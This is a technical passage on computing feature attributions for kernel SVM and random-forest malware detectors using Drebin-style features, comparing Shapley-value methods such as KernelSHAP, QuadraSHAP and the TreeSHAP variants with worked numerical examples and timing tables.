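At the smallest γ, the SVM is almost linear and the choice of method hardly matters. At the largest γ, Gradient×Input is clearly the worst of the four methods. Occlusion did at least as well as Gradient×Input on all eleven data sets. Integrated Gradients, with ten points on the line, did better than Gradient×Input on seven data sets and worse on three, including a set of breast ultrasound images (0.338 against 0.222). LRP-SVM ranked first or second among all the methods on eight data sets, and it requires about as much computation as two evaluations of the SVM. None of the eleven data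 sets concerns malware, and none has close to the hundreds of thousands of sparse features in Drebin.

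## How are Shapley values computed for a kernel SVM?

In the three-feature example, the credit SMS and NET get depends on which one we add to the empty app first, and there is no reason in the detector to prefer either order. Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. It averages each feature's credit over all orders, which gives 0.508 for SMS and 0.124 for NET in this app.

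When the method explains a detector, the features are the players and the score is what they share. A value function v gives the model's output v(S) when only the features in a set S, called a coalition, count as known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain j. The difference on the right is what j adds to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random order: they can come in |S|! orders, the features after j in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, and all features together in d! orders.

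Shapley showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of several games, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

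*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that Shapley values are unique by starting with games in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some set T, and 0 otherwise. The members of T are interchangeable and all other features are null players, so the axioms allow only one division, which gives each member of T 1/|T|. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its division too.

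The formula is slow to compute because each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three features have 8 coalitions, but an app with 100 strings has about 10³⁰. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) tested direct computation in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* and found that it could handle at most 20 features in 20 seconds.

### What the score is when a feature is missing

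An SVM cannot score an app without a value for every feature, so we have to choose how to define v(S). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several definitions, three of which apply to any model.

The baseline value function takes the missing features from one reference input, such as the empty app. The interventional value function does this with many background inputs and averages the resulting scores. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, the interventional Shapley values are the averages of the baseline Shapley values over those background inputs.

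The conditional value function averages the score over the inputs that agree with the app on the features in S, so the known features affect the expected values of the missing ones. Suppose the two support vectors of the example were the only apps. If we knew that an app has SMS, we would also know that it lacks LAUNCH, and we could determine its score from either fact. The two features would therefore get Shapley values of 0.316 each.

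Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute because the distribution of the missing features given the known ones is usually unknown and, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, must be approximated. Using the training data as the distribution works badly when features are rare. In Drebin data, for example, a component name may occur in only one app, so fixing that feature leaves no other app to average over. Conditional values can also credit a feature that the model never uses.

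A fourth rule exists only for models built from products. The RBF kernel is such a product, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) = Πⱼ exp(−γ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²)

Each feature contributes one factor, which is 1 if the app and the support vector agree on it. The neutral-factor rule sets the factors of the features missing from S to 1, so it compares the app with each support vector only on the features in S. It needs no reference input or background data.

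The axioms constrain how v is divided among the features, so they give a unique answer only after someone has chosen v. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result cannot justify one Shapley method over another, because the methods use different value functions and give very different results. The table shows how the results differ for the three-feature app, whose score is 0.632.

| Value function | SMS | NET | LAUNCH | Sum |
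|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: empty app | 0.508 | 0.124 | 0 | 0.632 |
| Baseline: benign support vector | 0.632 | 0 | 0.632 | 1.264 |
| Interventional: average over these two baselines | 0.570 | 0.062 | 0.316 | 0.948 |
| Neutral factor | 0.316 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.632 |

The first and last rows have the same sum but measure different things. With the empty app as baseline, the values show how the score builds up as one adds the app's strings. LAUNCH gets zero because the app does not contain it. NET gets credit because adding it to an app that already has SMS raises the score from 0.383 to 0.632.

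The neutral-factor rule measures how features make the app more similar to some support vectors than to others. When no features are compared, every support vector matches the app perfectly, so the malicious and benign support vectors cancel and the score is 0. Including NET doesn't change the score, because the app and both support vectors have it. The app differs from the benign support vector on both SMS and LAUNCH, so including either one lowers the app's similarity to that support vector and raises the score. SMS and LAUNCH have the same effect, so they split the 0.632 equally.

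An analyst could easily misread the 0.316 for LAUNCH, since it credits the app's lack of that feature. Leaving SMS out of the comparison is different from removing it from the app, so the baseline rule, which scores real combinations of zeros and ones, is better for finding out what deleting a string would do.

*RKHS-SHAP* (Chau, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports a long-running dispute over the interventional and conditional rules. Critics of the interventional rule object that it scores unrealistic inputs, while its defenders argue that it correctly represents a missing feature. A third position is that the interventional rule is true to the model and the conditional rule is true to the data, so the choice depends on the application. An analyst auditing a detector is examining the model, which favours the interventional or baseline rule.

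### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which made Shapley values popular for explaining models. The paper defines SHAP values by the conditional rule but optionally assumes that features are independent when computing them, which turns the conditional rule into the interventional one. KernelSHAP, the paper's method for arbitrary models, uses the interventional rule by default, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

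KernelSHAP replaces the sum over orders by a regression. It describes each coalition by a vector z of zeros and ones and fits the linear function φ₀ + Σⱼ φⱼzⱼ to the values v(z), giving a coalition of size s the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to be exact there. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression includes all coalitions. The "kernel" in the name is this weighting and has nothing to do with the kernel of an SVM.

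With the empty app as baseline, the example involves only SMS and NET. Their fitted values must sum to 0.632 and, with equal weights, come as close as possible to v = 0.383 for SMS alone and v = 0 for NET alone. The best fit overshoots both by 0.124, which again gives 0.508 for SMS and 0.124 for NET.

In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions and gives the most weight to the smallest and largest ones. With 100 features, all coalitions of size 1 together weigh 25 times as much as all those of size 50, although there are far fewer of them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) reduced the sampling error by drawing each coalition together with its complement. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) changed the sampling probabilities and proved an error guarantee for the regression fit as a whole, with a number of model evaluations that grows almost linearly with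 the number of features. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the most effective estimators now fit a structured model whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, such as a polynomial or boosted trees.

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet measured the sampling error for support vector regression with an RBF kernel, using paired sampling and the same value function for the sampled and exact values. They summed the relative errors of all features. With 10 features, the total was about 0.005 after 200 coalitions. With 50 features, it was above 9 after 200 coalitions, above 1 after 10,000, and close to 0.05 after 100,000. They conclude that sampling is unreliable in high dimensions. A total of 1 over 50 features is an average error of only 2% per feature, but 50 features is very few for a malware detector.

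### RKHS-SHAP: the value function without repeated scoring

KernelSHAP needs many coalitions and, for each one, the model's score on every background input. Chau and colleagues removed the second requirement for kernel methods, which search for a solution in a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

Let k_S be the similarity computed on the features in S alone, and let z₁, …, z_m be the background apps. For a product kernel, the interventional value function is

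v(S) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k_S(x, xᵢ) · (1/m) Σ_r k_rest(z_r, xᵢ)

where k_rest uses the missing features. The average on the right does not involve the app x, so one can compute it once per coalition and reuse it for every app. For the conditional rule, RKHS-SHAP weights the data by their similarity to the app on the known features, with weights that come from a kernel regression. This avoids estimating a separate probability distribution for each coalition.

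Chau and colleagues tested RKHS-SHAP on 3,000 points with two features that depend on each other along a curve, a case in which they could work out the true Shapley values. The interventional version is mathematically equivalent to KernelSHAP, so it was exactly as accurate, and it ran significantly faster. The conditional version was more accurate than a method that assumes normally distributed features, at every degree of curvature they tried. RKHS-SHAP still gets the Shapley values from KernelSHAP's regression, so it also has to sample coalitions when there are many features.

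### PKeX-Shapley: using the product

PKeX-Shapley, the method of Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, needs no sampling. It applies the neutral-factor rule to product kernels. By linearity, one can treat each support vector separately and add up the results with the weights αᵢyᵢ. Write uⱼ for the factor exp(−γ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²) of feature j. The value of a coalition is then the product of its factors, and adding feature j multiplies that product by uⱼ. Feature j therefore adds

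(uⱼ − 1) · Π_{l∈S} u_l

The Shapley weight depends only on the size of S, so the method can group the coalitions by size. For three other features with factors p, q and r, the coalitions of size 1 contribute p + q + r, those of size 2 contribute pq + pr + qr, and the one of size 3 contributes pqr. These sums are the coefficients of s, s² and s³ in the polynomial

(1 + ps)(1 + qs)(1 + rs)

Multiplying out the brackets one at a time gives the total for every coalition size without listing any coalitions. With d features, this takes about d² steps, whereas the list would have 2^(d−1) entries.

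Computing each feature's Shapley value requires a polynomial that leaves out that feature's bracket. To avoid rebuilding the polynomial from scratch for every feature, PKeX-Shapley stores the partial products from the left and from the right, then combines the partial products on either side of the missing bracket. For n support vectors, computing all d Shapley values takes O(d²n) time, or O(dn) per feature. Memory use also grows as d²n.

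### QuadraSHAP: an integral instead of a sum

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, replaced the polynomial by an integral. The Shapley weight of a coalition of size s satisfies

s! (d − s − 1)! / d! = ∫₀¹ tˢ (1 − t)^(d−s−1) dt

One can picture this as features arriving at random times between 0 and 1, which puts them in a random order. If feature j arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t. A feature that has arrived contributes its factor u_l and one that has not contributes 1, so its average factor is 1 − t + t·u_l. Because the arrivals are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Averaging over t gives, for one support vector,

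φⱼ = (uⱼ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π_{l≠j} (1 − t + t·u_l) dt

In the example, the benign support vector differs from the app in SMS and LAUNCH, so these features each have a factor of exp(−0.5) = 0.607, while NET has a factor of 1. For SMS, the integrand is 1 − 0.393t, which integrates to 0.803. Multiplying this by 0.607 − 1 gives −0.316, and multiplying by the support vector's coefficient of −1 gives +0.316. The malicious support vector contributes nothing because all its factors are 1.

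The same formula covers the baseline rule if one replaces the 1 for a missing feature by the factor ũ_l of the reference input:

φⱼ = (uⱼ − ũⱼ) ∫₀¹ Π_{l≠j} ((1 − t)·ũ_l + t·u_l) dt

With the empty app as the baseline, the malicious support vector contributes 0.316 each to the Shapley values of SMS and NET. The benign support vector has NET but not SMS, so it contributes −0.192 to NET and +0.192 to SMS. The totals are 0.508 for SMS and 0.124 for NET. For the interventional rule, one computes these values with each background input as the baseline and averages them.

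Hama and colleagues set aside this interpolation between real zero-or-one inputs as too slow for models in general, but a product kernel makes it fast enough to use.

The integrand is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard way to integrate a function by evaluating it at chosen points called nodes, gives the exact integral with d/2 nodes, rounded up. Far fewer nodes give an excellent approximation if most factors are close to their replacements. QuadraSHAP first uses the factors to calculate a bound on the error, then picks enough nodes to keep every attribution within a chosen tolerance. In tests with RBF kernel regression, it chose four or five nodes for a tolerance of one millionth, whether there were 50 features or 1,000.

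### How long the computation takes

The table gives the median time in seconds to explain one input, for the neutral-factor rule and a QuadraSHAP tolerance of one millionth. The synthetic tests each use 50 inputs to RBF kernel regression models fitted to 800 examples. The text tests use 20 texts from each collection as inputs to RBF-kernel SVMs with 5,000 features. Each feature measures how prominent a word or word pair is in a text.

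| Test | Features | PKeX-Shapley, CPU | QuadraSHAP, CPU | QuadraSHAP, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 0.171 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Synthetic | 500 | 17.5 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 79.4 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Synthetic | 5,000 | over 300 | 0.296 | 0.082 |
| SMS spam | 5,000 | over 300 | 1.54 | 0.385 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 5,000 | over 300 | 4.14 | 1.23 |
| Emotion messages | 5,000 | over 300 | 6.07 | 1.35 |
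| IMDb film reviews | 5,000 | over 300 | 7.98 | 2.12 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 5,000 | over 300 | 23.8 | 4.93 |

PKeX-Shapley did not finish any of the 100 texts within the 300-second limit. It computes exact values, while QuadraSHAP approximates them, but QuadraSHAP's largest error on the texts was below one billionth, too small for an analyst to notice. The times probably differ between the collections because larger training sets usually produce more support vectors. The number of training texts rises in the same order as the times, from 4,459 for SMS spam to 67,349 for SST-2.

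Another test compared QuadraSHAP with KernelSHAP on 80 texts, using the interventional rule with 30 background texts per collection. KernelSHAP drew 1,000 samples per text and took 3 to 20 seconds. QuadraSHAP took less than a second, but it ran on a GPU and KernelSHAP ran on a CPU. KernelSHAP's largest error on a text was typically between 10% and 43% of the text's largest attribution, depending on the collection. Because 1,000 samples is small for 5,000 features, these errors don't show the best accuracy KernelSHAP can reach.

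### Zero-or-one features and the size of Drebin

None of these tests used malware features. The data most similar to Drebin in this literature comes from chemistry, where a compound is represented by a sparse vector that records which substructures it contains. In *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) explained an RBF-kernel SVM with 5,487 such features. For each support vector, their method, SVERAD, needs only the number of features that the support vector and the compound share and the number that only one of them has. For that support vector, the shared features all get the same attribution as each other, and so do the differing features.

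SVERAD resembles the neutral-factor rule except that it sets the similarity of the empty coalition to 0. A coalition of shared features has similarity 1, so shared features get credit for the match. In the three-feature example, this gives 0.483 for SMS, 0.167 for NET and −0.017 for LAUNCH. The sum is again 0.632, but LAUNCH's attribution has the opposite sign from its neutral-factor value.

SVERAD's values had a median correlation of only 0.12 with KernelSHAP's. Mastropietro and colleagues take this as evidence that KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values poorly for SVMs. However, KernelSHAP used the interventional rule with 100 background compounds, so the two methods were estimating different quantities, and the correlation might be low even without sampling error. For a random forest trained on the same compounds, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, an exact method for trees, both used the interventional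 rule, and their correlation was 0.994.

A million Drebin features would be far too many for PKeX-Shapley, which would have to store about 10¹² numbers, or several terabytes, for each support vector. QuadraSHAP's computation grows in proportion to the number of features if the number of nodes stays the same. Multiplying the timings on text data by 200 gives 5 to 80 minutes per app on a CPU. QuadraSHAP's largest reported test had 396,065 features and took 0.36 seconds per explanation on a GPU, but it used a survival model with one product for each of 30 background patients, whereas an SVM has one for each support vector.

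These estimates assume that the program processes all million features, but it can skip any feature whose factor is the same whether the feature is present or missing. With the empty app as baseline, it can skip every string that the app being explained does not contain. An app with 100 strings is then a game with 100 players, and 50 nodes give exact values however many strings the rest of the collection contains.

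The neutral-factor rule becomes simpler still. If an app differs from support vector i in Dᵢ strings, each of those strings has the factor exp(−γ), so they are interchangeable. By symmetry and efficiency they share the total equally, and the Shapley value of string j is

φⱼ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (k(x, xᵢ) − 1) / Dᵢ, summed over the support vectors that differ from the app in string j

The formula no longer contains an integral, and computing it takes one pass over the strings that differ, about as much work as scoring the app once. It uses the same support vectors as the gradient but weights them differently. In the gradient, a support vector's influence approaches zero as its similarity to the app does, but in this formula a very distant support vector keeps a weight of about 1/Dᵢ, so the attributions do not fade where the score is flat.

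## How can the trees of a random forest explain one of its decisions?

A random forest has no useful gradient, because its score jumps at the thresholds in its trees and is flat everywhere else. Gradient×Input would give every feature zero, and so would Integrated Gradients, because it would average only zeros even if the app's score differs greatly from the baseline's.

The training data show how many apps reach each node of a tree and what share of them are malicious. That share is the tree's expected output for an app when only the results of the tests leading to that node are known. An explanation can use the shares at the intermediate nodes on an app's path as well as the one at the final leaf.

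### Following the app down each tree

Ando Saabas proposed the simplest way to do this, which Lundberg and Lee call a path method. One follows the app from the top of a tree to its leaf and notes the malicious share at each node. Whenever a test changes that share, the feature in the test gets the change as credit. For the forest, one averages the credits over the trees:

φⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ Σ (share after the test − share before it)

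where the inner sum runs over the tests on feature j along the app's path in tree t. All the intermediate shares cancel in the total, so the forest's score equals the average share at the top of the trees plus the credits of all features. Saabas's package treeinterpreter's *Package for interpreting scikit-learn's tree based model predictions* reports exactly this sum for forests trained with scikit-learn, a Python library. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) is an earlier published relative of the idea.

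The credits add up to the difference between an app's score and the share of malicious apps at the top of the trees. In the relabelled Drebin data, about one app in 23 is malicious, so a forest trained on those proportions starts at about 0.04. If it gives an app a score of 0.9, the credits add up to the remaining 0.86.

Unlike Gradient×Input, this method can also give credit to absent features. An app takes the "absent" branch on many tests, and the method then credits the change in the share to a string that the app does not have. An analyst who wants to know where to look in the app should separate these entries from those for strings the app contains.

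### The order of the tests

The trouble with the path method shows up in the smallest possible example. Take again a rule under which an app is malicious only if it has two features, here SMS and NET, and suppose that the training data contain equal numbers of the four possible apps. A tree tests SMS first and NET second. An app with both features passes through these nodes:

| Node | Malicious share | Credit |
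|---|---|---|
| top of the tree | 0.25 | |
| after the test on SMS | 0.50 | SMS: 0.25 |
| after the test on NET | 1.00 | NET: 0.50 |

NET gets twice as much credit as SMS, although the two features play the same role in the rule. A tree that tests NET first makes the same predictions for all four apps, but it assigns a credit of 0.50 to SMS and 0.25 to NET.

Shapley values average each feature's contribution over both orders. The expected output is 0.25 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only SMS or only NET is known, and 1 when both are known. Each feature therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.375.

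The imbalance gets worse in deeper trees. If a file must have ten features at once to count as malware, and the data are again evenly spread, the path method gives the top feature about 0.001 and the bottom one 0.5. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is awkward because training picks the most informative test first, so the features near the top are likely to be the most important.

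When a rule depends on a combination of features, the feature tested first can even get no credit. Suppose an app is malicious when it has exactly one of two features. The share of malicious apps stays at 0.5 after the first test, and the second test determines the classification, so the second feature gets all the credit. *Random forest interpretation* (2016), a post about the treeinterpreter package, acknowledges that this is clearly wrong and proposes reporting one joint contribution for all the features tested up to that point.

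Averaging over trees can bring the path method's values closer to the Shapley values. In a forest made of the two small trees above, SMS and NET each get (0.25 + 0.50)/2 = 0.375, which is their Shapley value. Lundberg and colleagues prove more generally that the path method's values equal SHAP values if all features are zero-or-one and the forest consists of infinitely many totally random, fully grown trees. Every path in such a tree tests all the features in a random order, so one tree gives the credits for one order, and the whole forest covers all the orders equally often.

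Drebin features meet the zero-or-one condition, but real forests do not meet the others. They have a limited number of trees, each path tests only a small fraction of the features, and training does not choose the tests at random. Adding trees still brings the two closer, as Lundberg and colleagues observed in experiments. The remaining error is hard to predict for any one app because it depends on where the trees test its features.

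### Consistency

Comparing two attributions makes sense only if a larger number means a larger effect. Consistency is part of this requirement. Suppose adding feature j to any coalition of features raises the output of model f′ at least as much as that of model f. A consistent method then gives j at least as large an attribution in f′ as in f. Shapley values have this property, but the path method does not.

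Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show the failure with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 for anyone with a cough. The patients are spread evenly over the four combinations, and because cough matters more in model B, its tree tests cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the attributions are:

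| | Fever, model A | Cough, model A | Fever, model B | Cough, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path method | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley values | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough has a larger effect in model B, but the path method lowers its credit from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. This flaw in the path method was also a practical problem at the time, because the method was built into XGBoost, a popular library for tree models (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*).

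The 2018 work also includes a survey in which 34 people from an online job marketplace divided the 60 points by which model A raises the patient's risk. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path method does. These results are weak evidence of what a malware analyst would want from a forest of several hundred trees.

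### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values directly from the trees. It needs v(S), the expected output when only the features in a coalition S count as known. To compute v(S), the original version follows the app's branch wherever a tree tests a feature in S. Where the tree tests a feature outside S, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training apps at that node that went that way. The value v(S) is the weighted sum of the leaves it reaches.

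Doing this separately for every coalition would take exponential time. TreeSHAP avoids this by treating each leaf as a separate small game. For each feature j tested on the way to the leaf, let zⱼ be the share of training apps at that test that went towards the leaf. Let oⱼ be 1 if the explained app goes the same way and 0 otherwise. The leaf's contribution to v(S) is its output multiplied by oⱼ for every known feature and by zⱼ for every missing one.

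This is a product, as in the RBF kernel, so the integral used for the kernel SVM works here too:

φⱼ = output · (oⱼ − zⱼ) ∫₀¹ Π_{l≠j} ((1 − t)·z_l + t·o_l) dt

where the product runs over the other features on the path. Only one leaf in the SMS and NET tree has an output other than 0. Both of its z are 0.5 and both of its o are 1, so SMS gets 0.5 · ∫(0.5 + 0.5t) dt = 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.375, as before.

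The original algorithm reaches the same result without an integral. As it moves down the tree, it keeps a list that records, for each coalition size, how much of those coalitions' Shapley weight flows into the current branch. A step called EXTEND lengthens the list when the path reaches a new feature. At a leaf, the UNWIND step removes one feature at a time to work out what that feature adds to the coalitions without it. UNWIND also handles paths that test the same feature twice, although a second test is never useful for zero-or-one features.

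A path of depth D tests at most D features, and removing one of them takes about D steps. Each leaf therefore takes about D² steps, and a forest of T trees with up to L leaves each takes O(TLD²) time. The total number of features hardly affects the running time, because a leaf contributes zero to any feature that its path does not test. This suits Drebin, where each tree tests a tiny fraction of the strings. In the 2018 experiments, TreeSHAP explained a prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

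Unlike the path method, TreeSHAP visits every leaf, so it can credit a feature that the app's own path never tests. For example, if an app has NET but lacks SMS, and the tree stops as soon as SMS is absent, the path method gives SMS −0.25 and NET 0. TreeSHAP gives SMS −0.375 and NET +0.125, because NET would count towards malicious if the value of SMS were unknown.

### What the two versions assume about missing features

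The version described so far is path-dependent TreeSHAP. When a test uses a feature outside the coalition, this version assumes that the feature is present as often as it was among the training apps that reached the test. Those apps followed the same branches to get there, so the proportion depends on the features tested higher up, whether or not they belong to the coalition. It doesn't depend on coalition features that the tree tests only further down.

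Interventional TreeSHAP applies the interventional rule to the trees, so it assumes that the missing features vary independently of the known ones. The missing features still depend on each other, because they all come from the same background app. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a full proof that the algorithm computes the Shapley values under this rule.

For one background app, the algorithm follows both apps down the tree and takes both branches only where the apps differ. Suppose the path to a leaf involves V differing features, U of which have the explained app's value. The algorithm adds the leaf's output times (U − 1)!(V − U)!/V! to the attribution of each of those U features, and subtracts the output times U!(V − U − 1)!/V! from the attribution of each of the others. With R background apps, it runs once for each and averages the results, which takes O(TRL) time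 in total.

In the example, SMS and NET get 0.5 each if the background is the empty app. If the background is all four possible apps, they get 0.375 each, the same as in the path-dependent version. The two versions agree here because the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

For example, suppose the rule stays the same but the training data changes, so that 40% of the apps have both features, 40% have neither, 10% have only the first, and 10% have only the second. The two orders of tests still produce identical predictions.

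| | SMS, tree tests SMS first | NET, tree tests SMS first | SMS, tree tests NET first | NET, tree tests NET first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path method | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP divides the credit even less evenly here than the path method does. In the tree that tests SMS first, knowing SMS raises the chance of NET from 0.5 to 0.8, because 80% of the training apps in that branch have NET. Knowing NET leaves the chance of SMS at 0.5, because the tree tests SMS before NET. The order of the tests therefore makes the algorithm use the conditional rule when only SMS is known and the interventional rule when only NET is known. Using either rule throughout would give both features 0.30.

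*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that two trees with the same predictions can get different path-dependent values. It also proves that these values need not approach the interventional ones, however much data one uses for the proportions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also concludes that path-dependent values can depend on how a tree is constructed. It adds that the path method has the same defect, while interventional and conditional values do not.

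The consistency guarantee still holds, but it is weaker than it sounds. It compares the expected outputs v(S) of two models, and in the path-dependent version those outputs depend on how training built the trees.

Correlated features are common in Drebin data. An app that uses a permission also requests it, by the definition of the feature sets, and usually contains the matching API call. The interventional version is therefore safer for an audit.

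*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) instead uses the path-dependent version, because the interventional one scores unrealistic mixtures, which someone could exploit to manipulate the explanations. This is a real concern with an untrusted model but matters less to an analyst who trained the forest herself.

Many users probably never make the choice themselves, because the widely used Python library SHAP currently defaults to the interventional version if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent one otherwise. Its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples. The library also has an "approximate" option that runs the path method, with a warning that it puts too much weight on the lower splits. If a report describes its results only as "TreeSHAP values", readers can't tell which of these assumptions were used.

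### Credit for pairs of features

A single number per feature cannot show that SMS and NET matter only in combination. SHAP interaction values separate each feature's own effect from the effect of the combination. For each pair, they measure how much more the two features contribute together than separately, averaged over subsets of the other features.

In the evenly spread example, the extra amount is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. The score exceeds the starting value by 0.75, of which 0.25 is for SMS, 0.25 for NET and 0.25 for the pair. Splitting the pair's share equally between the two features gives each its earlier attribution of 0.375. The pair's share shows an analyst that the permission to send messages would have counted for less without internet access, which the plain attributions do not show.

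The original method takes a lot of computing time because it repeats TreeSHAP for every feature. A detector with thousands of features also has far too many pairs to read through. In practice one would look only at pairs among the features with the largest attributions.

### Faster algorithms and deep trees

Most work since TreeSHAP has aimed to compute explanations faster, and deep trees are the main difficulty. Trees in a random forest often grow without a depth limit, and on sparse features they can become very deep because a test on a rare string splits off only a few apps. The table shows how the computing time for explaining one app grows, leaving out constant factors.

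| Algorithm | Missing features | Time | Behaviour in deep trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | path-dependent | TLD² | loses accuracy beyond depth 32 in one test |
| Linear TreeSHAP | path-dependent | TLD | large rounding errors |
| TreeGrad-Shap | path-dependent | TLD | stable |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | path-dependent | TL in practice | stable |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | interventional | TRL | slow with many background apps |
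| WOODELF | interventional | preparation grows as 3^D | out of memory beyond depth 15 |
| WOODELF-HD | interventional | preparation grows as 2^D | feasible up to depth 21 |

Linear TreeSHAP, from 2022, replaced the lists of coalition sizes with polynomials and removed one factor of D. It recovers the Shapley values by solving a system of equations, which magnifies rounding errors by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. TreeGrad-Shap, a method by Li and colleagues, evaluates the integral above at D/2 points, so it never needs the polynomial's coefficients. Li and colleagues tested it on single decision trees from scikit-learn and found that the error of Linear TreeSHAP can be up to 10¹⁵ times that of TreeGrad-Shap.

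Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) derived the same computation differently in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* and found that eight points are enough in practice. Eight points give the exact integral for paths with up to 16 different features, and the error stayed at the level of ordinary rounding in trees with up to 48. On 12 XGBoost models, the method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. For pairs of features, it was 3.8 to 58 times as fast.

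XGBoost has adopted Quadrature-TreeSHAP, and the Python library shapiq uses it for path-dependent explanations of tree models in general. None of the 12 test models was a random forest. The formula for a leaf is the same in a random forest as in those models, so the method should be just as accurate, but the speed-up may differ with the shape of the trees.

The interventional version is slow because it repeats the work for every pair of explained app and background app. WOODELF, the algorithm of *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), avoids this repetition. For each leaf, it records which tests on the path to that leaf an app passes, as a string of zeros and ones. Background apps with the same string have the same effect on that leaf, so the algorithm counts them and handles them together. On the data sets tested, WOODELF was 16 to 31 times as fast as earlier methods on a CPU.

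The number of possible strings doubles with each level of the tree, and the number of relevant pairs of strings triples. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) uses a regularity in the table of pairs to store and process only one of its diagonals. At depth 12, it finished a task in under two minutes, compared with 58 minutes for WOODELF. At depth 21, it still ran on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory. For a forest with deeper trees, the older interventional algorithm with a few hundred background apps remains the practical choice, since its running time does not grow exponentially with depth.

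Li and colleagues also question whether even exact Shapley values are the right way to rank features. A good ranking should find a set of features that keeps the score high on its own, while the remaining features give a low score. They prove that any attribution method with the linearity property does no better than guessing at some comparisons between such sets, because it compresses the outputs for all 2ᵈ subsets of d features into d numbers.

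An alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, searches for such a set directly and averages the gradients computed along the way. On nine data sets, including one about spam e-mail, the features it ranked highest raised a decision tree's score faster than those ranked highest by the Shapley value and related methods. However, it does not satisfy linearity, and its numbers are not guaranteed to add up to the score, so it is better suited to deciding which strings to inspect first than to accounting for the whole score.

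### Random forests and boosted trees

XGBoost and LightGBM build boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and the model adds up their outputs. TreeSHAP works on both random forests and boosted trees, but its attributions have different units. A scikit-learn random forest outputs a probability, so an attribution of 0.1 adds ten percentage points. For XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, the SHAP library by default explains the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of malware divided by the probability of benign. An attribution of 0.1 then multiplies the odds by about 1.1, and its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the score.

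An analyst therefore cannot compare the sizes of attributions from a random forest and a boosted detector directly. The library can convert a boosted model's explanation to probabilities, but only in the interventional version. The conversion may also change the order of the features, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability much more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

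## Can a simpler or smoother model stand in for the detector?

TreeSHAP needs access to the trees, and Gradient×Input needs a score with usable gradients. An analyst who has neither can train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the detector and explain that model instead. The surrogate can imitate the detector on all files (global) or only near one file (local). *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, supports both. For a global surrogate, it trains a tree on the training data, using the black box's labels. For a local surrogate, it trains the tree on artificial neighbours of one input, also labelled by the black box, so the explanation is valid only for that input.

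In both cases, the explanation describes the surrogate. Whether it also describes the detector depends on fidelity, which is how closely the two match.

### LIME, a linear model around one app

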